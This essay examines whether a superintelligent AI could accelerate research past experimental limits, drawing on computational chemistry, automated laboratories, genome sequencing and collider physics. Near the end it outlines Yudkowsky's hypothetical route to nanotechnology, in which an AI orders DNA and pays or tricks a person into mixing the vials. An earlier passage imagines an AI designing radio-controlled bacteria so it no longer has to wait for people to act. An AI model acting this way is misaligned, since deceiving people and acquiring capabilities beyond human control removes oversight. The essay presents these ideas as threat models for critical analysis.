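If scientists know the laws that govern something, they may be able to calculate the result of an experiment without running it. Since 1926, physicists have had the equation that describes how electrons behave in molecules. In principle, most of chemistry follows from it, but solving it can take too much computation to be practical.

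| Method | How the cost grows with size n | Effect of doubling the molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory, a widely used approximation | about n<sup>3</sup> | 8 times the cost |
| Coupled cluster, a much more accurate approximation | about n<sup>7</sup> | 128 times the cost |
| Exact solution for a fixed set of orbitals | exponentially | hundreds of billions of times the cost |

An orbital is a region that an electron can occupy. The exact method has to track every way of placing the electrons in the orbitals. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> arrangements for 20 electrons in 20 orbitals, and about 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> for 40 electrons in 40 orbitals. A thousand times more computing power would let the exact method handle only about five more electrons and five more orbitals. The same increase would let coupled cluster handle a molecule 2.7 times as large, and density functional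 theory one ten times as large.

Better thinking can help by finding better approximations, and learned simulators are a recent example. In 2025, Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations. Producing it took about six billion processor-hours, or nearly 700,000 years on a single processor core. A neural network trained on such data can predict a new molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms about 10,000 times as fast as a density functional calculation can.

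This is a large gain for anyone who needs to screen millions of molecules. But the network is trained to reproduce the results of density functional theory, so it reproduces that theory's errors too, and it is less reliable for molecules unlike those in its training data. Chemists still need laboratory measurements, or more exact calculations on small molecules, to find where the approximation fails.

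BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, applies a similar idea to the movement of proteins. It can generate thousands of a protein's shapes per hour on one graphics chip. It was trained on measured structures, laboratory measurements of protein stability, and over 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, a very large amount for this kind of simulation. It estimates differences in stability to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is close enough to be useful. However, it was built for proteins on their own, and it doesn't predict how quickly a protein moves from one shape to another.

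Even a superintelligence that knew the laws and had plenty of computing power couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is less than a week. A millionfold improvement would add about 40 days. Real forecasts would gain less, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster.

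Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), asks whether such limits would stop an AI from far surpassing people. Sceptics had argued that beyond some point more intelligence helps little, because predicting further ahead takes exponentially more computing and measurement. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are near them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory.

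His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament about world events, which he describes in an earlier draft, Sotala (2016). The best amateur forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Many of these top forecasters spent no more than a few hours a day on their forecasts. This shows that people with good judgement can learn much more from the same public information, but we can't infer from it how much further an AI could go. Most of the questions also had yes-or-no answers that were known within about a year, so they were much easier than predicting the course of a century.

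A simulation can also fail because nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. A cell that makes 100 molecules of some protein an hour and loses 10% of its stock an hour will settle at 1,000 molecules. A cell that makes and loses the protein ten times as fast will also settle at 1,000. But if a drug stops production, the protein will take about seven hours to fall by half in the first cell and about 40 minutes in the second. If the drug team has measured only the amount of protein, its simulation can't predict which will happen until somebody measures one of the rates. A whole human cell has many thousands of such rates, and biologists have measured few of them under natural conditions.

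This is why Kelly's point about checking a simulated cell against real ones still holds, although each successful check makes further checks less necessary. If a model has correctly predicted a thousand experiments of some kind, researchers may reasonably skip the next one. But if all thousand lasted a week, researchers would have much less reason to trust the model's predictions about ageing over decades.

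Sotala also argues that a learner can get feedback from old records, in reply to the objection that an AI could learn only by interacting with the world, at the world's pace. Serious chess players study published games by guessing the master's next move and then looking it up, and they spend more time on this than on playing opponents. An AI could do the same with thousands of games at once, or with recorded conversations, and test its predictions as fast as it could read.

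The method works well when the existing data contain the answer. A biologist's AI could hide half of an old dataset from itself, predict the hidden half and learn from its mistakes, much as the students in Yudkowsky's story did with the first 32 rows. But it could not look up the effect of a drug that nobody had tried. Sotala's draft says that physics "would probably need novel experiments", but that an AI might gain enough ability from fields that don't need them, such as mathematics and software security.

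## Can experiments be made faster, fewer or more parallel?

If no existing record shows what a new drug does, somebody has to test it. Kelly treats the pace of such tests as fixed, because a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways around this limit: running each test faster, getting more out of each test, running many tests at once, and choosing better tests to begin with. Ordinary laboratories already do all four, so the disagreement is about how far each can go.

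### Running each test faster

Many experiments go faster when they are smaller. *Think Twice* suggests that an AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The time an object takes to fall grows with the square root of the height. A fall of 56 metres, about the height of the tower, takes 3.4 seconds, and a fall a million times shorter takes a thousandth of that. But detecting the same percentage difference between two falling grains would require a clock a thousand times more precise.

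Shrinking an experiment helps even more when molecules have to spread through a liquid, because the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule in still water takes about eight minutes to spread one millimetre, but about five seconds to spread a tenth of a millimetre.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an automated laboratory that runs its reactions in small flowing droplets. In a study published in May 2026 by researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University, PoLARIS carried out 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. On average, it made a sample, measured it and adjusted the recipe every six minutes.

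Using a smaller dish doesn't make cells age faster. *Think Twice* proposes building networks of chemicals that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. Researchers would first have to check such a network against real cells, as Kelly says of computer simulations, but could then reuse it many times.

A different test may also give the same answer sooner. The drug team might find a chemical change in the second week that predicts how much the cells will have aged by the tenth. The team would need at least one full ten-week comparison to confirm this, unless old records already contained one, but each later round could take two weeks.

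The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a quick test can be useful even if it is unreliable, because an experimenter can run it many times in parallel. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If the chemical change in week two has nothing to do with ageing, all 25 tests will mislead the team in the same way.

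Some of the waiting in present-day research has causes other than the speed of natural processes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. Robots prepared and measured the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

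One reaction usually took 20 hours, so the six rounds could have taken five days if the laboratory had run every plate in a round at once. They took six months. The first round alone filled 146 plates. Staff also reformulated ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately, bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. The last three rounds were faster, at about 20 days each.

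OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and this timetable supports that claim. The project could have gone up to about 36 times as fast without any change to the chemistry. An AI could have removed some of the delay by thinking, for instance by predicting which ingredients would cause trouble, but it would have needed more robots and quicker deliveries to remove the rest.

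Yudkowsky and Soares suggest more radical ways to avoid such delays. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it could control the bacterium directly instead of waiting for people to carry out its instructions. But engineering a microbe to make even one complex drug has often taken human teams years, and an AI would first have to develop these bacteria with the slower methods they were meant to replace.

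### Getting more from each test

People already learn more from each experiment when experiments are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software engineers with engineers who build space probes. Software engineers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails. Probe engineers spend years getting the probe right, fill it with instruments, and make the instruments adjustable from Earth in case somebody has a new idea after launch.

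A very fast mind would have reason to design every slow experiment as carefully as engineers design a space probe. At a thousand times human speed, ten weeks is equivalent to about 190 years of human thought, so even a very long effort to improve the design would be worthwhile.

The drug team could start by testing its forty drugs in six dishes instead of forty. It would number the drugs from 1 to 40 and write each number as six binary digits. Every drug with a 1 as its first digit would go into the first dish, every drug with a 1 as its second digit into the second dish, and so on. If exactly one drug works, the cells will age more slowly in the dishes that contain it, and those dishes show which digits of its number are 1. The test still takes ten weeks, but it leaves room in the incubator for 34 more dishes.

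The scheme is fragile. If two drugs work, the pattern of results may wrongly point to a third. Some dishes would contain 20 drugs, which might interfere with one another, and a single poisonous drug would ruin every dish it went into. A better thinker could design mixtures that allowed for some of these problems and untangle the results afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast AI to accept such messy data because thinking would take it less time than running more tests.

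Biologists have a more reliable way to test many genes at once. They switch off thousands of different genes in a single culture, one gene in each cell, and later read the DNA to see which cells survived. Each cell is a separate test, so the effects of different genes mostly don't mix.

Chemists can sometimes combine tests too. In October 2026, the company Molecule.one and Google used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to help look for a new chemical reaction. In one of the final runs, chemists carried out seven experiments in the same vessel and six succeeded, according to the company's account, as reported by the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна in *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*.

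Better instruments are another way to get more from a test. *Think Twice* says that with better sensors, ten cells might be enough for an experiment that now needs a million. That may be true when the difficulty is detecting a faint signal, but better sensors don't reduce the natural spread between cells. The average of ten cells is uncertain by about a third of that spread, and the average of a million by a thousandth.

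### Running many tests at once

*Think Twice* describes a screening machine that transfers 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, so a millilitre of a compound would last for more than 40,000 tests. If robots became much cheaper, warehouses of such machines might run hundreds of millions of experiments simultaneously.

How much time this saves depends on the question. Suppose a drug starts to work above some threshold dose, and the team wants to find the threshold among a million possible doses. With one test per round, it should test the middle dose, discard half the range, and test the middle of what remains. With k tests per round, it can divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts and learn which part contains the threshold. The number of rounds needed to search N doses is therefore

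rounds = log N / log(k + 1), rounded up

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time if each round takes ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 weeks |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 60 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 30 weeks |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 20 weeks |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 10 weeks |

Running tests in parallel saves a lot of time at first. With 99 tests per round, the team finishes in 30 weeks instead of nearly four years, using about fifteen times as many tests. But the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the logarithm of k + 1, where k is the number of tests per round, so halving the rounds means squaring k + 1. Going from two rounds to one takes 500 times as many tests in total. More tests can't reduce the time any further, because a single round takes ten weeks.

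Parallel testing saves the most time when the possibilities have no useful order, so that each result reveals little about the others. Suppose one of a million unrelated molecules works and each test rules out only one of them. Testing one at a time could take a million rounds, while a machine that tests 1,536 at once needs at most 652. A second machine would halve that number.

Researchers can also start a later round before they know the result of an earlier one. The drug team's three rounds cover forty drugs, eight processes and one new drug, for a total of 49 tests over thirty weeks. The team could instead run all three rounds at once, checking all forty drugs against all eight processes and preparing a new drug for each process. It would finish in ten weeks rather than thirty, but would need 368 tests, 7.5 times as many.

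Every extra round multiplies the number of combinations to test. The method also fails if the real answer isn't on the list. If the drug acts on a ninth process nobody has considered, the team will have to start another round anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related suggestion, to skip the test and build a device that works whichever theory is true. They say GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, a forerunner of the GPS satellites, launched in 1977, carried a clock with a relativistic correction that its operators could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained almost exactly as much time as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched it on. The example still supports their point, since preparing for both answers cost little compared with launching another satellite.

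Governments have sometimes paid to pursue several approaches at once on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium, before anyone knew which route would succeed. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation in the Second World War went three or four times as fast as before, but calls the figure subjective. I trust the estimate even less than the paper does, because some of its examples are older than the war. British engineers demonstrated radar in 1935, and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the war began.

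### What the Human Genome Project shows

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people repeatedly noticing bottlenecks and removing them. They say the project was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years.

The schedule and the budget roughly match the official announcement, NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The institute, which led the American part of the work, reported that the project finished two and a half years before its deadline at the end of 2005 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The saving is less certain in a later NHGRI fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, which says that exact accounting was difficult because funders in several countries shared the cost, and that most people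 agree the total was close to the original $3 billion.

The claim about the final two years is misleading because researchers had read most of the sequence earlier, though they did most of the finishing late in the project. In June 2000, nearly three years before the end, they announced a working draft that covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome. The draft had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of it met the project's standard for finished sequence. By April 2003 the researchers had finished 99% of the gene-containing part, with fewer than 400 gaps left.

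The Human Genome Project took twelve and a half years to finish work scheduled for fifteen, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. This comparison understates what the project achieved, because the planners had expected from the start that technology would improve. The draft also arrived a year early, according to DOE's *Research Goals*.

The years since 2003 are better evidence. One of NHGRI's goals then was to sequence a person's genome for less than $1,000. Companies came close in the mid-2010s, and a modern machine can read a genome in less than a day. This is easier than what the original project did, because the results can be compared with a finished reference. Even so, few people in 1990 would have guessed that the wait could shrink from years to hours.

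Genome sequencing was unusually well suited to parallel work because nobody needs to read one stretch of DNA before starting on another. Twenty centres in six countries could therefore work at the same time. But the last gaps lay mostly in repetitive stretches that the existing method could not read reliably, so more machines of the same kind would not have helped. Another group of researchers filled these gaps in 2022, after engineers had developed ways to read much longer pieces of DNA.

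### Choosing better tests

*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. Luuk's model showed how this could happen in principle. The best place to look for real examples is a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an early example of an autonomous laboratory, and also a cautionary one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes how its robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. Recipes based on published work produced 35 of them, and the laboratory found recipes for the other six by learning from its failures.

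Leeman and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. By their analysis, about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted, and the automated X-ray analysis had failed to tell the difference. If software makes such errors, running experiments faster only produces them more quickly. The Berkeley team accepted that people could analyse the X-ray data more carefully, but maintained that the laboratory had done what it was built to do.

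Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden were more cautious with a system that studies yeast. The system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, The Brighter Side of News reports in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. It combined these patterns with laboratory measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress. The researchers then chose hypotheses about five of the 16 amino acids to test.

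*Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian account of the same work, describes the tests. Robots grew each culture for about 20 hours and repeated every variant ten times. Some predictions were correct, including one that arginine would make caffeine more harmful to the yeast. Others were wrong. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast less tolerant of high sugar levels, but lysine protected it. In several tests with formic acid, a control substance had at least as strong an effect as the amino acid, so the researchers did not count those results as confirmation.

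The system also found that an earlier experiment had already answered one of its new questions, so it skipped the test. The gain was small, but people often miss such overlaps, and an AI with a complete record of past experiments could avoid many redundant tests.

The experiment with GPT-5 and Ginkgo had the more practical goal of making the protein more cheaply. Smith and colleagues reduced the cost from $698 per gram, with the best previous method, to $422, and produced 27% more protein per litre. In each round the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed an automatic check. The team found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates that the laboratory then ran.

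It is harder to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed. Results jumped in the fourth round, but by then the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and a paper describing the previous best recipe. They had also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Smith and colleagues do not report a matching series of experiments in which people or a simpler program chose the mixtures. Because the project tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds, it is better evidence for the value of testing many mixtures than for the value of choosing them well. The Decoder's article *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

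The search for a new reaction at Molecule.one shows how the two can work together. The team began on 2 October and had an idea for the reaction within three days. On 12 October, Gemini and the company's software took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then checked and corrected. Most of the experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed.

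One experiment that left out the troublesome ingredient did work. The team replaced the ingredient, changed the conditions, and got the desired product in 37 of the next 96 attempts. By 1 November it had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. The variety of the first batch made up for a mistake in the plan. If the team had run only the test it thought most promising, it would probably have learned much less from the failure.

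Drawing up the plan took half an hour of a project that lasted about a month, so even a much faster planner would have saved almost no time. A planner that spotted the incompatible ingredients, though, might have saved a whole round. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University wrote in *Science* in August 2026 about the growing gap between how quickly algorithms propose experiments and how quickly laboratories can run them. He suggests connecting laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results and avoid repeating their tests.

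### Who does the work by hand?

Robots can raise a laboratory's throughput by working around the clock. A laboratory that runs all week works 168 hours, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that do this, on subjects from batteries to cancer treatments. They still need people when something goes wrong.

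The self-driving laboratories of 2026 depend on people in other ways. At Chalmers, people prepared the starting solutions, carried some of the plates between machines that weren't connected, and checked the plans for safety. Ginkgo's staff loaded and unloaded materials, wrote all the instructions for the robots, and set the limits within which GPT-5 could choose what went into each mixture.

An AI might instead tell inexperienced people what to do. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biology tasks with either mid-2025 language models or only ordinary internet resources. Very few people in either group completed the core series, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The group with language models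 did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

The trial is fairly good evidence that written advice from those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. People learn to handle cells and tiny volumes of liquid partly by practice, and beginners may not notice the mistakes they would need to tell an adviser about. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also doesn't show how much newer models would help, especially if they could watch through a camera, or how much an experienced technician would gain.

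Manual skill could therefore remain scarce for some time after skilled thinking becomes plentiful, because people can copy an AI but not a technician. Robots fall in between. Once engineers have worked out a reliable procedure on one robot, they can load it onto every identical machine, but somebody still has to build the machines.

### Have experiments already reached their speed limit?

Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some crucial experiments may be impossible to speed up, but they argue that research in general is nowhere near its maximum speed. They say advanced projects today are held back by the cost and scarcity of good scientists, and that companies complain about this rather than about nature being too slow. It would be a strange coincidence, they argue, if the same laboratories were also running their experiments as fast as anyone could. With twice as many scientists in the world,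 some would surely find faster methods.

A shortage of scientists doesn't show that a laboratory has all the experiments it could use, because laboratories balance their spending between the two. A sensible manager buys another incubator when scientists are always waiting for a free one, and hires another scientist when incubators stand empty. After enough of these decisions, an extra dollar spent on either brings the same benefit, so people and experiments can easily be scarce at the same time. In automated laboratories, according to Smith and colleagues, materials already cost more than staff.

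This reply is right about the amount of equipment but does not refute Loosemore and Goertzel's argument about speed. A laboratory can be short of both scientists and incubators even though a much faster test is possible and nobody has thought of it. The history of genome sequencing suggests that such undiscovered methods are common. Loosemore and Goertzel are therefore probably right that more thinkers would find faster methods, but a thousand times as much thinking would not necessarily make experiments a thousand times as fast.

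Their evidence from companies' complaints is weaker, because companies that avoid slow research have no reason to complain about how long it takes. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that drug companies run far more trials on advanced cancers than on early ones. Trials of early cancers take longer, because patients survive longer and a drug's benefit takes more time to appear.

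General statements about research also hide the slowest cases. One reader of *Think Twice* expected that as civilisation accelerates, its slowest parts will hold back the rest, and cited the Large Hadron Collider as the best current example.

If thinking took almost no time, a laboratory's AI would have good reason to spend most of its time improving its experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine it replacing the slow growth of a silicon crystal with a clever micro-experiment that yields the same information. They admit that nobody can fully know in advance which slow experiments can be replaced this way.

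## How long does large apparatus take to build, and could better manufacturing shorten it?

Laboratories can often find quicker tests for cells or powders, but some questions need a machine that nobody has built yet. The usual example, which Kelly also uses, is the particle collider. He is right that colliders have to be very large, but much of the wait for them is due to funding.

### Why colliders are so large

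A collider drives two beams of particles into each other. Some of the collision's energy can turn into new particles, but creating a particle of mass m takes at least mc<sup>2</sup> of energy, so heavy particles appear only in very energetic collisions. Physicists measure this energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt. A billion electronvolts is 1 GeV, slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, and 1,000 GeV is 1 TeV.

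The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sends protons around a ring about 11,000 times a second, so that they pass the same accelerating equipment again and again. Magnets keep them on the ring. A magnetic field B pushes a particle of charge e and speed v sideways with a force evB, and holding a particle of momentum p on a circle of radius ρ takes a force pv/ρ. Setting the two equal gives p = eBρ, which in physicists' units becomes

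p (in GeV/c) = 0.3 × B (in tesla) × ρ (in metres)

For particles this fast, a momentum of 1 GeV/c means an energy of very nearly 1 GeV. CERN's *Beam Parameters and Definitions*, a chapter of the LHC's design report, lists a field of 8.33 tesla and a bending radius of 2,804 metres. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 0.3 gives a proton energy of about 7,000 GeV, or 7 TeV. The 1,232 bending magnets fill about two-thirds of the 26.7-kilometre ring, and the rest holds detectors, accelerating equipment and other magnets.

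Doubling the energy therefore takes a ring twice as large or magnets twice as strong. *Ultimate Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2023) gives the highest fields each kind of magnet is likely to reach. The last two columns follow from the formula, assuming magnets fill the same share of the ring as they do now.

| Magnet | Field | Ring needed for 7 TeV protons | Proton energy in the LHC's tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
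| Ordinary electromagnet | 2 tesla | 111 km | 1.7 TeV |
| Niobium–titanium superconductor, as in the LHC | 8.33 tesla | 26.7 km | 7 TeV |
| Niobium–tin superconductor | 16 tesla | 14 km | 13 TeV |
| High-temperature superconductor, at the most | 40 tesla | 6 km | 34 TeV |

By Shiltsev's figures, the most energetic cosmic rays hit protons with about a hundred times the LHC's collision energy. But such a ray strikes any given square kilometre of the Earth about once a century, and nobody can arrange for it to hit a detector.

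Physicists also need many collisions, because the interesting reactions are rare. The expected number of reactions is the cross-section, a measure of how likely the reaction is, multiplied by the total number of chances the collider has provided. Shiltsev gives the example of a reaction that the LHC would produce about 1,200 times in a year of running. Many cross-sections shrink with the square of the energy, so a collider with ten times the energy may need a hundred times the collision rate.

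Even 1,200 events may be inconclusive if other reactions produce similar-looking ones. Suppose a new particle would add 100 events a year to 10,000 background events a year. Random variation in the background is about the square root of 10,000, which is also 100, so one year's excess could easily be chance. After t years the excess is 100t and the variation is 100√t, so the excess is √t times the variation. Physicists usually claim a discovery only when this ratio reaches five, which would take 25 years.

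Better analysis could shorten that wait. A method that removed three-quarters of the background without losing any of the signal would cut the 25 years to about six. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, judges that the bottleneck in high-energy physics has already shifted toward managing complexity, which suggests that better analysis could still help a lot. More machines would also help, because collisions are independent and 25 identical colliders could collect 25 years of data in one year.

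### How long the Higgs boson took

Peter Higgs, and independently Robert Brout and François Englert, published the theory behind the Higgs boson in 1964. Teams from two experiments at the LHC announced the particle 48 years later, on 4 July 2012. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* gives the dates of the machine's approval and first beam, and CERN's anniversary history gives the date of its first high-energy collisions.

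| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 to December 1994 | 30 years | Theory developed, and earlier colliders searched without success |
| December 1994 to September 2008 | 13 years 9 months | CERN built the LHC |
| September 2008 to March 2010 | 18 months | Engineers repaired an early fault and prepared the machine |
| March 2010 to July 2012 | 2 years 4 months | Physicists collected and analysed collisions |

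Nobody could have built the LHC in 1964, but physicists might have discovered the Higgs boson sooner with a better guess about its mass, which the theory did not fix. CERN's previous collider, LEP, ran in the same tunnel from 1989 to 2000 and reached 209 GeV. Physicists used it to look for a Higgs boson produced together with a Z boson. With the masses now known, about 125 and 91 GeV, that takes 216 GeV, about 3% more than LEP reached.

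In 2009 the physicists Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used a speculative theory of gravity to predict that the Higgs boson would have a mass of about 126 GeV. Other physicists had published very different predictions, and only a collider could show which was right. But if someone had made a convincing case for 126 GeV in the 1990s, CERN would have had a strong reason to raise the energy of its LEP collider slightly. A better theorist would still need a collider to test the prediction, but might show that a smaller one is enough.

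### The next collider

CERN wants to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new 91-kilometre tunnel. Its first stage would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, to study the Higgs boson precisely. Electrons are so light that they lose a lot of energy when magnets bend their path, so even this first stage, with less than a twentieth of the LHC's collision energy, needs a very large ring. CERN's *Future Circular Collider* estimates the cost at 15 billion Swiss francs over about 12 years, with the tunnel making up about a third, and gives these dates:

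| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Further studies | 2026 to 2032 |
| Decision on whether to build | 2028 |
| Tunnel and other civil engineering | 2033 to 2040 |
| Installation of the machine | after 2038 |
| Start of operation | after 2045 |

Elsewhere on the same page, CERN puts the start in the late 2040s. Nobody has approved the project. In May 2026 the CERN Council named it the preferred next flagship (CERN, 2026) and asked the management to find a workable way to pay for it. Swissinfo's *Cern* reports that CERN's member states would probably cover half the cost and the laboratory hopes for €3 billion from the European Union. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described the coming negotiations as difficult. A second stage would collide protons at 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy, but only after about 2070, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa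 planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026).

### What could a cleverer designer save?

If all the studies and decisions took no time, CERN could start digging in 2026 instead of 2033. First collisions would then come in about 12 years rather than 19, which is about 1.6 times as fast.

The 12 years of physical work could also be shortened. Shiltsev finds that large accelerators have usually taken five to eleven years to build, and that the pace is often limited by how much a laboratory can spend in a year, which depends on how many experts it can find. AI could supply much of that expertise. He also finds that construction time grows roughly with the square root of the cost, so a design that cost half as much would take about 30% less time to build.

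Crews can dig a tunnel from many places at once. The FCC would have eight access points, on average about 11 kilometres apart. A boring machine advancing 15 metres a day would take about two years to get from one to the next, so eight machines could dig the whole ring in that time. Sixteen machines, starting from both ends of each stretch, could dig it in one year. But crews would first have to sink shafts about 200 metres deep, and they could install magnets in a stretch of tunnel only after it was dug.

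Stronger magnets would shrink the ring, as the formula shows. A more radical idea is to replace the accelerating equipment with a plasma, a gas of free electrons and charged atoms. The best present equipment gives a particle about 0.1 GeV per metre, so a straight 1 TeV accelerator would be 10 kilometres long. A laser pulse or a bunch of particles passing through a plasma can leave a wave behind it that pushes electrons about a hundred times as hard. Shiltsev thinks a whole machine might average 2 to 5 GeV per metre, which would shorten the accelerator to between 200 and 500 metres.

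The difficulty is passing the beam from one plasma stage to the next. At 5 GeV per stage, a 1 TeV beam needs 200 stages. If each stage lost 1% of the particles, only 13% would reach the end, and in a 7 TeV beam with 1,400 stages, less than one in a million would. A panel of accelerator experts cited by Shiltsev expected a 15 TeV plasma collider to need more than ten years of research before the project could start. A fast thinker could probably speed up this research, because a test of one stage lasts a tiny fraction of a second and a laser can repeat it many times a minute.

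Every collider design must supply the energy for its beams. Shiltsev shows that at fixed beam power, the collision rate falls as the energy rises, whereas physicists want higher rates at higher energies. Engineers also need about a year to get a new collider working, and have taken up to nine years to reach the planned collision rate.

### Would a seed AI need new particle physics?

Kelly's collider is a good example of a slow experiment, but hardly anything else a seed AI might want to do depends on it. Breaking a chemical bond or moving an electron inside a chip takes a few electronvolts, while the LHC's collisions have trillions of times as much energy. Nobody expects to build anything out of Higgs bosons, because they decay in less than a billionth of a trillionth of a second.

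The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that existing experiments would already have produced or detected any unknown particle that interacts with ordinary matter strongly enough to affect everyday things. Unknown particles may exist, but they must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect how a cell or a transistor works. If he is right, the known laws that govern chemistry, electronics and biology are complete.

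This removes the need for new laws but leaves plenty to find out. Chemists still need experiments on large molecules, for instance, because the exact calculations take too long. In fusion, another of Kelly's examples, physicists know the relevant laws but can't yet reliably calculate how a hot, turbulent plasma will behave in a new reactor, so they have to build one.

Fusion also shows how better components can make large apparatus smaller. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has a plasma ring with a radius of 6.2 metres, and its operators don't plan to run it on its full fuel mix of deuterium and tritium until 2039. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is using stronger superconducting magnets to build SPARC, a reactor whose plasma ring has a radius of 1.85 metres. The power from each cubic metre of plasma rises roughly with the fourth power of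 the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about sixteen times the power from the same volume. SPARC is still unproven in operation, but its design could let researchers study fusion power with a much smaller machine.

### Nanotechnology and the mail-order proteins

A seed AI would need instruments, chips and robots long before it needed a collider, so its progress would depend on how quickly factories can turn a design into an object. Loosemore and Goertzel expect molecular-scale manufacturing to speed this up. They describe a "virtuous cycle", an idea they credit to the nanotechnology pioneer Josh Hall, in which an advanced AI would accelerate nanotechnology research and nanotechnology would in turn make research faster.

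They also support their view that experiments are far from any speed limit by noting that current physics does not rule out even femtotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of atomic nuclei. This is weak support, because many things that physics permits have no known method of construction, and the cycle can start only when somebody makes a first useful device with existing tools.

Yudkowsky described how an AI might do this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Kelly had mocked an earlier version of the scenario without naming its author. It has five steps:

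1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into whatever shape it needs.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order.
3. It pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a primitive device that takes instructions, perhaps from sound played into the beaker.
5. That device builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

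Yudkowsky thought the whole sequence might take about a week. The first two steps look much more realistic now than they did then. Researchers routinely design new proteins by computer, and many companies sell DNA to order. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. The fourth step is the hard one, because nobody has designed proteins that assemble into a machine that can build arbitrary structures on command.

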